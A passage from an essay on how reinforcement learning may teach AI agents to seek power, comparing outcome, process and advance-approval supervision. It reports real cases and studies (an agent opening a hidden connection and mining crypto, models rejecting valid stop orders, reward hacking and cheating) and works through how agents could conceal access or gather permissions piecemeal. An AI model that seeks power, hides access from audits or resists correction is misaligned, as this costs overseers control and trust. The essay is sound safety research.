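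*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, gives a rule for how fast this happens. The logit of each action changes on average by the action's probability times its advantage, scaled by the learning rate. Before that scaling, the change is 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.018 for extra access and 0.90 × (−0.02) = −0.018 for holding back. The rule gives the following speeds at other starting probabilities, with the speed at 10% set to 1.

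| Attempts with extra access | Average success | Advantage of taking it | Advantage of holding back | Speed at which the share grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2% | +19.8 | −0.2 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 62% | +18 | −2 | 1 |
| 50% | 70% | +10 | −10 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 78% | +2 | −18 | 1 |

The habit grows very slowly while it is rare, then quickly, and levels off once it is nearly universal. By then the average success rate is close to 80%, so ordinary extra access gives almost no advantage. A bolder version that succeeds 90% of the time, perhaps because the agent also switches off an approval step, would start with an advantage of about 10 points. The same rule can therefore produce escalation, but only while bolder versions work better, and more access rights stop helping once the agent has every right a migration could use.

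The agent also has to try the action before training can reward it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this with small language models that played text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The researchers rewarded the models only for finishing the puzzle, and used a common training method that compares a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every one fails, the model learns nothing from that group.

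A model's chance of learning to switch depended on the expected number of groups containing an attempt that switched and won. The chance was one in ten with about 10 such groups, one in two with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80. When the models rarely switched at the start, none of 90 runs learned to, and training reduced their already small tendency to switch by between a quarter and a half. Yet with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. If power-seeking behaves the same way, a short training run in which it dies out is poor evidence of what would happen in a longer one.

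Runs that learned to switch tools usually learned to do so for every kind of obstacle at once. In one such run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine kinds of obstacle, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general rule to try the other tool when the usual one fails. An AI that learned a similar rule about access could grab for some kind of power in a situation where it had never done so before. To an observer, this would look like the harder case, even though the AI had no long-term plan. The experiment illustrates this mechanism but does not show that AIs learn to seek access this way, because the models had at most 85 million parameters and the puzzles involved nothing like power.

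Power-seeking is also rewarded only if the power helps before the episode ends. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant objects that training currently counts results over a short period, so sneaky power-seeking would seldom improve them in time. Administrator rights can help within minutes, but money or influence usually takes longer. The objection weakens as developers train agents on longer tasks.

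One incident shows how hard the loop is to recognise in practice. In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that a team affiliated with Alibaba had caught an agent called ROME trying to mine cryptocurrency during its training. The agent had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, no prompt had triggered these actions and the task did not require them. Under the loop, such actions should become more frequent, but the researchers, quoted in Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say*, saw them recur "with no clear temporal pattern". It is also unclear what reward would have strengthened the mining if it did nothing for the task.

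### The motives that benefit

Any motive that leads the agent to take the access earns the 18 points. The agent may want the migration to succeed and treat access as a means. It may be a reward-seeker, one of the fitness-seekers in Mallen's classification, and take the access because the check will then pass. Or it may have no aim, only a learned habit of choosing the widest option whenever a permissions screen appears. All three do better than the motive the company wants, because an agent that takes only what the task needs declines the access and succeeds 60% of the time.

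Unlike the other two, the habit persists wherever the screen looks familiar, even on jobs where access neither helps nor raises the score.

Geodesic uses the same rule to model competition between motives that earn equal reward. Suppose that the agent takes the access as a means in 6% of attempts and from habit in 4%. Both motives have an advantage of 18 points, but the more common one gets the larger update, 0.0108 against 0.0072. Under this rule, the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 1 before training to 2.25 to 1 when the agent takes the access in half of its attempts, and to about 12 to 1 when it does so in 99%.

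Here each attempt comes from a single motive. In the earlier example with two weights, both motives contributed to every decision, and training narrowed the ratio between them. Nobody knows which example is closer to how a language model works. Geodesic raises the possibility that several motives usually share responsibility for one action, and suggests that a scheming motive might then weaken relative to an honest one, because it explains honest behaviour slightly less well.

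Chance also affects which motives an AI learns. When Geodesic simulated training on limited samples, runs that began with an even split ended with very different mixtures, depending on which option the policy happened to try first. Small batches and large updates increased these differences. In another simulation, three runs began with different shares of an aligned and a misaligned motive. Their success rates were identical throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations.

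An agent that starts out well-behaved is less likely to stay that way when misbehavior earns more reward. Geodesic gives an example in which honest work solves 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeds. If hacking is rare at first, the simulated policy learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to the hack. Similarly, starting with a restrained agent in the migration example only delays the shift to using the extra access. The length of the delay depends on how rarely the agent tries that access at first.

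### Means that turn into ends

An AI that wants access as a means has to work out for each job whether access will help. If access has nearly always helped, an AI that wants it for its own sake will take the same actions with less reasoning. Training could then turn access from a means into an end, as seems to have happened with the mouse that kept collecting keys after it had enough for every chest.

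*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an earlier version of that experiment, with boxes instead of chests, and gives a definition that helps to interpret it. A policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. By this definition, access has become an end for the AI if it predicts which actions will leave it with more access and prefers them whatever the job. An AI that picks up useless keys may be doing this, or it may have a habit of picking up keys that involves no prediction.

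This change might not happen. Gaining access takes steps and sometimes needs approval, so an AI that wants it for its own sake wastes effort on jobs where access doesn't help. Unlike the mouse, a language model also starts out knowing what administrator rights are for, so it can easily work out whether a job needs them. Reinforcement may also become too weak to create a new desire. Once the agent takes the access in 99% of attempts, doing so has an advantage of only 0.2 points, so a liking for access would have to form early, while the agent still often doesn't take it.

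### Why many goals favour keeping options open

The arguments so far are about which actions training reinforces. Instrumental convergence, the theory that power is useful for most goals, is instead about what an agent would do if it already had a goal.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man to illustrate why agents with different goals tend to stay alive. Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, so it goes left. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes the agent go right. For every way of assigning the values that favours death, two others favour staying alive, because staying alive leaves more outcomes within reach.

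Their general theorem replaces the values with any setting $\theta$ that steers a decision-making process, such as the reward function used in training. Let $f(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the process ends in the set of outcomes $X$. Suppose that every setting favouring $A$ over $B$ can be rearranged in $n$ ways to favour $B$ instead, and that no two of these rearrangements coincide. Then, among all the rearrangements of any one setting,

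$$\#\{\theta : f(B \mid \theta) > f(A \mid \theta)\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta : f(B \mid \theta) < f(A \mid \theta)\}$$

In the Pac-Man example $n$ is 2. The theorem also covers processes that choose imperfectly, such as a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and then picks the best. An agent that keeps its administrator rights can bring about more final states of the company's servers than one that returns them, so by this reasoning keeping the rights would be the better choice for most goals about those states.

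The theorem counts settings but does not measure how likely each one is. A company does not draw its reward function at random from all the rearrangements, so "two out of three" is not the chance that a particular agent will seek power. The theorem also applies only to processes that a different setting can redirect, which excludes an agent that always takes the same action whatever the setting.

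The answer can even reverse depending on what the settings attach value to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose that four of them lead to death. Most settings that attach value to first moves then favour a move that kills the player, while most that attach value to where the player ends up favour survival. The theory is therefore relevant to AIs that care about later outcomes, but whether training on results produces such an AI is a separate question. Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that a trained network may not optimise its reward function at all.

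Philosophers have raised further doubts. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, cite J. Dmitri Gallow's argument that agents with different goals will naturally choose different means. Two agents might both want options, but quite different ones. Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the safety concern remains despite these criticisms, but becomes more of an empirical question.

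### Varied training and reasoning about reward

Access helps with some jobs, but knowing what the grader wants helps with almost all of them. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when this breadth would lead training to favour reasoning about reward. It assumes that every episode either contains such reasoning or doesn't. The expected reward in environment $i$, meaning one kind of training task, is then

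$$R_i = p_i\,x_i + (1 - p_i)\,y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the AI reasons about reward, $x_i$ is its expected reward when it does, and $y_i$ is its expected reward when it relies on ordinary skill at the task. If $x_i$ is larger than $y_i$, training raises $p_i$. Both skills improve with practice, each in proportion to how often the AI uses it.

In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win out over ordinary skill in two ways. It can start with an advantage and keep it because ordinary skill improves too slowly to catch up, or it can start level and improve faster. With more environments, what the AI learns in one can also help in others. An AI that has learned to ask what the tests check in coding tasks can also ask what gets checked in a migration, while a trick for sorting lists doesn't transfer. In the model, adding environments has an effect like speeding up learning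 for whatever transfers best.

The essay then calculates the smallest number of environments needed for reasoning about reward to dominate. On logarithmic axes, a plot of this number against the probability that the AI reasons this way before training is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold fall in that probability multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor. Making such reasoning rare before training therefore does not prevent it from dominating if developers keep adding kinds of task. Simulations with up to 10,000 randomly varied environments showed the same pattern, although the author rescaled them in a way that makes only the slopes meaningful, not the absolute numbers.

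These results assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skill. *Physics of RL* also lists several simplifications it calls unrealistic. For example, it represents all reward-seeking in an environment with a single number, and it assumes that an AI that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at a task. Dropping that last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to learn. One commenter points out that the model also includes no penalty for the extra reasoning, which makes reward-seeking easier to learn in the model than it may be in practice. If thinking about the grader only adds a step before the AI uses its ordinary skill, training might favour the skill alone.

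Nobody has yet fitted the model to a real training run, but it suggests a drawback to the varied training that worked in the maze experiments. Jobs that call for restraint can weaken an AI's liking for access, but variety may also favour a motive that applies to every job. According to the essay, the same mathematics could describe instrumental power-seeking, if it were useful in enough environments to ask what power would help.

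### Measurements after outcome training

Alparslan and colleagues followed one family of models through training to see whether rewarding correct results increased this kind of behaviour. They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from Yufei He and colleagues' 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. It has 76 written scenarios on topics such as evading shutdown, copying oneself, hacking and hiding unwanted behaviour. In one, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and must say what it would do, including any steps people might not notice. Another model, GPT-4o, judges whether each answer shows the behaviour.

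The team tested 16 stages of OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers published its intermediate versions. After the model had learned from worked examples, 25.0% of its answers showed instrumental behaviour. Training on preferences between answers raised this to 38.2%. The rate reached 46.1% around step 200 of reinforcement learning with automatically checked results, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after worked examples to 22.4% in the final version.

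The fall is better established than the rise. Most of the increase came before outcome training began. Results at the other early stages of outcome training ranged from 34% to 41%, so the peak depends on a single measurement with a margin of about 12 points either way. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so if the model's reasoning grew longer during training, as often happens, later versions had less room to reach a plan.

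The result is evidence against the idea that outcome training always makes a model more inclined to seek power. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because extra access doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem. Alparslan and colleagues similarly argue that checks on mathematics and code give little direct incentive to acquire resources. They also caution that a model may still have such reasoning after it stops expressing it.

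*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a benchmark closer to the migration example, gives models real access to a computer. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, worked as administrators of a Linux system. Each did a series of ten tasks ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for 2,800 tasks in all. Taking more than a task needed could help but was never necessary. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. After this correction, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started later tasks without being asked. Azarm and colleagues think much of that came from confusion about its instructions rather than strategy.

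Power-seeking was more common in harder tasks. The judge flagged it in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, against 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. An agent that is stuck has more to gain from extra access, which the loop requires, but it also has more turns in which to get confused.

The low overall rates depend partly on definitions. The judges did not count unneeded administrator commands when these were standard practice, so they would not have counted some versions of the migration agent's behaviour. Azarm and colleagues scored resistance to a stop order separately. When they sent a security alert with the correct code telling the model to abandon its work, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it in 60% to 70% of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 40%. Refusing correction counts as power-seeking under the definition used here. The motive is again uncertain, because Opus argued that the alert was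 a trick, and an administrator who suspects an impostor should refuse. The benchmark tests finished products, so it cannot separate the effects of outcome training from those of everything else the developers did.

Højmark and colleagues come closer to isolating outcome training, but they measure reward-seeking instead of power-seeking. Besides the broken promises, they applied their method to neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four successive o3 checkpoints. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. All four checkpoints come from one run, so other effects of longer training could be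 responsible. The researchers checked several, including longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the change.

Rewarding outright cheating had a larger effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack its rewards shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred style, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training also found effects well beyond the tasks the model had cheated on.

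### The case for judging results

Defenders of outcome supervision can reply that careless checks are the problem. Where a program can test the result thoroughly, success is harder to fake than a plausible step. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent trained to do tasks through a computer's command line. A light check of its test runs found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but read the key from the program's memory. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected data by hand. Both attempts scored zero. However, the agent still cheated after its training, so a check that catches a hack does not guarantee that the model has lost the inclination to cheat.

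Byrnes concedes that step-by-step approval trains an AI to make its proposed steps look better than they are, and he expects its explanations to drift towards subtle manipulation of the auditors. By contrast, a reward based on whether a server is running doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the plan.

A better outcome check can also penalise the misuse of power directly. Suppose the company scores a migration zero if an audit finds that the agent took access the task did not need. If the audit catches a fraction $q$ of such cases, taking the access succeeds $0.8(1 - q)$ of the time. This falls below the 60% success rate of holding back once the audit catches more than a quarter of cases, without anyone scoring the agent's steps.

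The figures change if the agent can hide the access it takes. Suppose an audit finds open access half the time and concealed access a tenth of the time. Taking access openly then scores 40%, holding back scores 60%, and taking it secretly scores 72%, so training favours concealment. Ngo and colleagues warn more generally that penalising the misbehaviour supervisors catch can teach an AI which misbehaviour they miss. Checking for excess administrator rights may be straightforward, since a program can list every account and compare the list with what the migration required. It is much harder to write a check for influence over the people who approve the next migration.

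## What rewarding steps teaches when the overseer approves of gaining power

Outcome supervision rewards extra access only when the access makes success more likely. Under process supervision, an overseer can reward gaining access directly. For example, an engineer reviewing a migration plan may give the step "obtain administrator rights" a good score because she knows that migrations tend to go better with them. The agent then earns that score as soon as it has the rights, even if it never uses them.

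The engineer cares about the rights only because of the migration, but the score does not record this. The training algorithm adds the score to the reward for working servers, as though the company wanted both the rights and the working servers. The reward now mixes what the company wants with the engineer's beliefs about how to get it.

### Mixing means with ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, calculate how much harm such a mixture can do. They begin with Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and would do so whether she enjoys vegetables or eats them only for her health. The assistant should cook them more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

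To make the distinction exact, they give every state of the world two numbers. The reward $r(s)$ measures how much the person wants state $s$ for its own sake. The value $V_*(s)$ also counts what can follow from it:

$$V_*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \big(r(S_t) - r_*\big) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ when the agent starts in $s$ and follows the best policy, and $r_*$ is that policy's average reward per step. (Strictly, the sum is a limit as the discounting of later rewards goes to zero.) For a health-conscious Alice, vegetables have low reward and high value.

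The function that trains the AI is a proxy, $\hat r$. It conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, which makes no difference to which policy scores best. What matters is $\beta$, the degree of conflation. When it is small, the proxy is nearly the true reward. When it is 1, the proxy pays the AI for being in a good position to get reward as though that were the reward.

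Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example that even a little conflation can be disastrous, though it may seem harmless or even helpful because it encourages the AI to go where people think things are promising. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. When it leaves, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state.

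The best policy is always to move on. One of the paper's diagrams uses $\epsilon = 1/15$ and $M = 20$, so an average cycle lasts 17 steps, with 15 in the common state and one at each goal. The cycle earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 at every step.

If we set the common state's value to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself, but its value is high because the large reward is one step away. Putting these values into the definition gives the following proxy rewards.

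| Degree of conflation $\beta$ | Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Proxy reward at the terminal goal | Average per step for always moving on | Average per step for staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 19.78 | 1.31 | 2.55 |

At 20% conflation, the proxy reward is still far higher at the terminal goal than anywhere else, but the agent collects nearly twice as much overall by never going there. The policy that maximizes the proxy is then the worst one for the person. The agent's best policy under the proxy switches to this one at a $\beta$ of about 13%.

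So little conflation is enough because the agent can collect the reward of 20 only once in 17 steps, which makes it worth slightly more than 1 per step. A state where the agent can stay indefinitely only has to give more than that per step. Increasing the final reward does not help, because the value of being one step away from it grows too. With a very large $M$, the change happens at a $\beta$ of about 7%, close to $\epsilon$. Marklund and colleagues prove that any amount of conflation makes the agent settle at the instrumental goal and earn −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

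### Where the mixture does harm

The example suggests two warning signs in an environment: states with high reward that the agent can't visit often, and states with high value but rewards well below average that the agent can visit as often as it likes.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game, so an agent can reach the final goal only once. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there, because the learned function rewarded it for being on the way to the key.

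In a hypothetical case from the paper that concerns power more directly, people want an AI to shut itself down, and the proxy rewards each step towards shutdown. The AI can earn these rewards only while it is running, so its best policy is to keep approaching shutdown without reaching it. It would avoid shutdown because someone rewarded it for preparing to shut down, whereas the usual worry is that an AI will avoid shutdown as a means to other goals.

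Designers sometimes mix value into a reward deliberately, to speed up learning. They can also do this by accident when they fit a reward function to people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People consider where each clip leaves the agent, but the standard method assumes that they are judging only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single move, and the data are plentiful and connect all the states, the method learns the value function itself, up to a constant ($\beta = 1$). In the three-state example, with $\epsilon$ still at 1/15, this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever $M$ is larger than about 1.08. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

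The paper does not study overseers who approve of power-seeking steps, so applying it to them is an inference. It assigns rewards to states rather than actions, its agent runs forever, and its main theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect their definition to be too strict for most real settings. But the migration has both warning signs. The agent can finish it only once but can request new permissions repeatedly, and the permissions are worth nothing to the company in themselves. An engineer who scores each permission by how useful it might be gives a score closer to value than to reward.

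### Ten steps of approval

An invented example shows the effect in a task limited to ten steps. The agent's task is a migration, which takes one step to obtain access rights and nine steps of work. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing. The overseer also gives it 0.2 each time it acquires access of any kind, and nothing for ordinary work.

An agent that acquires access once and then finishes the migration earns 1.2, while one that acquires access ten times earns 2.0 without migrating anything. An agent cannot usefully combine the two, because a second acquisition leaves too little time to finish.

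The size of the bonus that causes this depends on the length of the task. With a bonus of $b$ and $H$ steps, finishing pays $1 + b$ and hoarding pays $Hb$, so hoarding wins when

$$b > \frac{1}{H-1}$$

The limit is 0.11 for ten steps and about 0.01 for a hundred. An approval score much smaller than the reward for finishing can therefore outweigh that reward over a long task.

The company would soon notice an agent that never finished the migration, but it might not notice a problem if the migration took one step instead of nine. The agent would then do best by acquiring access nine times and migrating the servers in the last step, for a total reward of 2.8. The servers would run and the final check would pass, but the agent would hold eight grants of access that it did not need.

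Language models have done something similar with reasoning steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on competition mathematics, rewarding it both for right answers and for each step that a second model scored as correct. The number of steps rose sharply, and the model did worse than one rewarded only for right answers. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and eventually wrote steps that were single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution received a reward of 146.42, compared with 1 for a right answer alone.

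Other ways of combining step scores have produced different tricks. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training run in which the method penalised longer lists of steps, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step. None of these models gained any power, and their overseer was a program that a person would have quickly overruled. But the results show that models trained with reinforcement learning learn to exploit a score that keeps rewarding a step after it has stopped helping.

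### Giving the bonus back

This kind of failure is older than language models. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. They give each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is, and pay the agent for changes in that number:

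$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The cyclist would gain potential by riding towards the goal and lose as much by riding away, so a full circle would earn it nothing.

In the migration, let the potential be 0.2 for each grant of access the agent holds, let $\gamma = 1$, and let the potential be 0 once the episode ends. If $s_1$ is the starting state, $s_H$ the state before the last action and $s_{\text{end}}$ the state after it, the bonuses add up to

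$$[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_H)] = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_1) = -\Phi(s_1)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the same on every path. This agent starts with no access, so its total is 0. It still receives 0.2 for acquiring access, but the final step subtracts everything it has received.

| What the agent does | Total with plain approval | Total with potential-based bonuses |
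|---|---|---|
| Acquires access once and finishes | 1.2 | 1 |
| Acquires access ten times and never finishes | 2.0 | 0 |
| Acquires access nine times and finishes (quick version) | 2.8 | 1 |

The general theorem is that adding such a bonus never changes which policies are best. Klassen (2016) goes through the proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper. The bonus lowers the expected return of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the actions keep their order. This also holds for policies that are not optimal, so a policy that is nearly the best under the new reward is nearly the best under the old one.

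Klassen notes that an estimate of the value function is a good choice of potential. So the same estimate that causes the failure in the three-state example when used as a reward is close to ideal as a potential. An overseer's belief that access is useful can safely guide an agent if the overseer rewards changes in the agent's prospects and takes that reward back at the end.

If the estimate of value is perfect, the bonus and the original reward add up to an average of 0 for the best action and a negative average for every other action. The agent then gains nothing by repeating a step that looks useful. Overseers could try to score actions this way directly, by how far each falls short of the best one available. But Marklund and colleagues cite work by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, who found that agents trained on approximate scores of this kind did poorly.

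Gao and colleagues use a related idea to stop their model from padding its solutions. One of their methods rewards each step with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which limits the total reward however many steps there are. Another caps step scores at zero, so a good step adds nothing to the total and a bad one lowers it. Both made training more stable. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that with two ordinary step-scoring models, rewards rose while answers grew repetitive and less accurate, but that a method that tied step rewards closely to the final result avoided this problem.

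Potential-based bonuses work only if the agent is trained on later rewards as well as immediate ones. Otherwise, the step that acquires access keeps its 0.2 bonus and the matching deduction falls on whatever action comes last. These bonuses would therefore not fix a method such as MONA, which passes no later reward back to earlier steps. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the original guarantee also assumes a potential that stays fixed throughout training. An engineer's opinion of what access is worth may change from week to week.

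A more basic limit is that the bonus no longer rewards hoarding, but nothing discourages it either. In the quick version in the table, the agent earns 1 whether it acquires access once or nine times. If the overseer used the potential to penalize permanent rights, that penalty would cancel out too. And when extra access raises the chance of success, as in the earlier example with success rates of 80% and 60%, the best policy still takes it. To forbid a kind of access, the overseer has to apply a penalty that doesn't cancel out.

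### What approved steps could teach

Suppose an overseer approves throughout training when an agent acquires access, and the agent learns to acquire it. The agent may want access for its own sake. It may want the overseer's approval and seek access as one way to get it. Or it may have learned the overseer's reason, that access helps with migrations, and want access only when it helps with them.

The company wants the agent to learn the reason, but approving every grant is a poor way to teach it. In the ten-step example, the overseer gives 0.2 for each of the ten grants, though the migration needs only the first. In the earlier model with two weights, rewarding an action strengthened the weight on every feature present. Rewarding the first grant would therefore strengthen both the response to task need and the liking for power, while rewarding the other nine would strengthen only the liking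 for power.

An AI could come to want approval wherever its overseer judges by appearances. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if a model rewards steps for looking plausible rather than for being valid, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. But a policy might do this without wanting anything, out of a habit of writing the kind of sentence that scores well.

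To tell the three motives apart, one needs jobs in which the overseer's opinion of the access differs from its actual usefulness.

| What the agent wants | The access would help, but the overseer would refuse it | The access is useless, but the overseer would approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Access itself | Takes it if it can | Takes it |
| The overseer's approval | Leaves it | Takes it |
| What the overseer wanted access for | Explains why the job needs it, and accepts a refusal | Leaves it |

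The bottom row assumes that the agent has also learned to respect the overseer's decision. An agent that cared only about the migration might take the access anyway, and would then look like an agent that wanted access until it was offered access that was useless for the migration. Results from a single job would also be weak evidence, because an agent that wants approval may argue for access if it expects to persuade the overseer, and an agent that wants access may not take it if it suspects a test. The comparison needs many jobs of both kinds and an agent that doesn't know which jobs are tests.

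These comparisons also have to happen outside training, because rewarding the agent for gaining useless access that the overseer approves of would itself push it towards wanting approval, just as rewarding a grader's mistakes favours an agent that seeks reward.

An agent that shares the overseer's reason for gaining access is also only as safe as that reason. If the engineer believes that spare access always proves useful eventually, an agent that has learned this belief will hoard access too. Unlike an agent that likes access for its own sake, though, it would have a reason to stop if someone showed it that the spare access was never used.

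### An overseer who can refuse

People who favour process supervision can reply that the overseer in the ten-step example is doing the job badly. An engineer who sees every step can approve the first grant and refuse the second, while a score that depends only on whether the servers run can't distinguish between them. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues more broadly that supervising steps helps avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game outcome measures.

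If the overseer gives 0.2 for the needed grant and nothing for the rest, the agent still earns 1.2 for finishing the task, but only 0.2 for making ten acquisitions without finishing. If extra access raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, it adds 0.2 to the expected reward, so a penalty of more than 0.2 outweighs the gain. The overseer can also apply the penalty the first time the agent tries to get extra access, before this becomes a habit. An audit at the end could find the extra access only if the agent still held it or had left a trace.

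The overseer doesn't have to recognise every needless grant. Suppose it subtracts 0.2 for each one it recognises and adds 0.2 for each one it misses. In the ten-step task, finishing is the better policy if the overseer recognises more than 22% of needless grants. In a hundred-step version, where finishing takes 99 steps of work, it has to recognise about 47%. When the work is quick and the agent can hoard and still finish, it has to recognise more than half.

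The reply fails if the overseer approves of the agent gaining power. An overseer can't refuse every request for access, because the agent can't migrate staff accounts without some administrator rights. If the engineer asks whether access would help, the answer is nearly always yes, so the engineer almost never refuses. The engineer has to ask instead whether the agent can do the job without the access, which requires knowing more about the job.

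A refusal can also be too weak if its penalty is smaller than what the access adds to later rewards. The engineer may also approve a step without understanding it. For example, the agent may propose running a long installation script, and the engineer may approve it without noticing a line that gives the agent power by creating a second administrator account. Such a line is even harder to catch if the agent writes persuasive explanations for its steps.

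Other steps look harmless because the engineer judges them one at a time. An agent might ask to read the staff list on Monday, reset passwords on Tuesday and edit the backup schedule on Wednesday, each time for a good reason. By Thursday it could lock everyone out and delete the backups, although none of the three permissions alone would have let it do so. To refuse in time, the engineer would have to score each request together with the access the agent already has.

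Few companies could afford to have an engineer read every step of millions of training episodes, so they would probably train a model on the engineer's judgements and use it to score the steps. If the engineer's choices reflected where each step might lead, but the standard training method treated them as judgements of the step alone, the model would learn to reward useful positions as if they were results.

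## Approval given before the action, with no reward from its consequences

An overseer's penalty for gaining extra access can be smaller than the increase in later rewards that the access brings. With advance approval, the AI is trained only on the overseer's score for the proposed action, so later rewards can't offset the penalty.

### One proposal at a time

In Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes describes it, each cycle starts with the AI thinking in a closed environment, where it can read a stored copy of the internet but can't send messages, run commands on other machines or talk to anyone. It then proposes one action, which may be a request to a person or a command that a simple script can run. For a small share of proposals, the developers pause the run and an overseer judges how sensible the action looks, perhaps by comparing it with what the AI proposes when it thinks through the same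 step again. The training algorithm uses this score to adjust the AI, but only for its thinking since the previous proposal, and treats everything earlier as fixed.

When nobody is auditing, the script carries out each proposal, so the AI can still work through a long project without waiting for people.

Suppose the migration agent thinks for ten minutes and proposes to give itself permanent administrator rights. The engineer scores this 0.7, because it would work, and would have scored rights that expire after eight hours 0.8. As before, the migration succeeds 80% of the time with the extra access and 60% of the time without it. If training also counts a later reward of 1 for success, the permanent rights have an expected total of 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 and the temporary ones 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so training favours the permanent ones. Under advance approval, only the engineer's scores count, so training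 favours the temporary ones. This holds even if she doesn't recognise that permanent rights are dangerous, as long as she scores the temporary ones slightly higher.

Approval given before the action breaks the reinforcement loop, because the AI is not rewarded for the action's results. The loop could still form if the AI gets out of the closed environment while it is thinking. It might stumble on a way to reach the internet, produce a better proposal because of it, and learn to do it again. Byrnes considers this far-fetched and thinks ordinary security work could prevent it. It looks less far-fetched now that the ROME agent has opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training, though better security is still the obvious remedy.

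### What the objective gives an incentive to control

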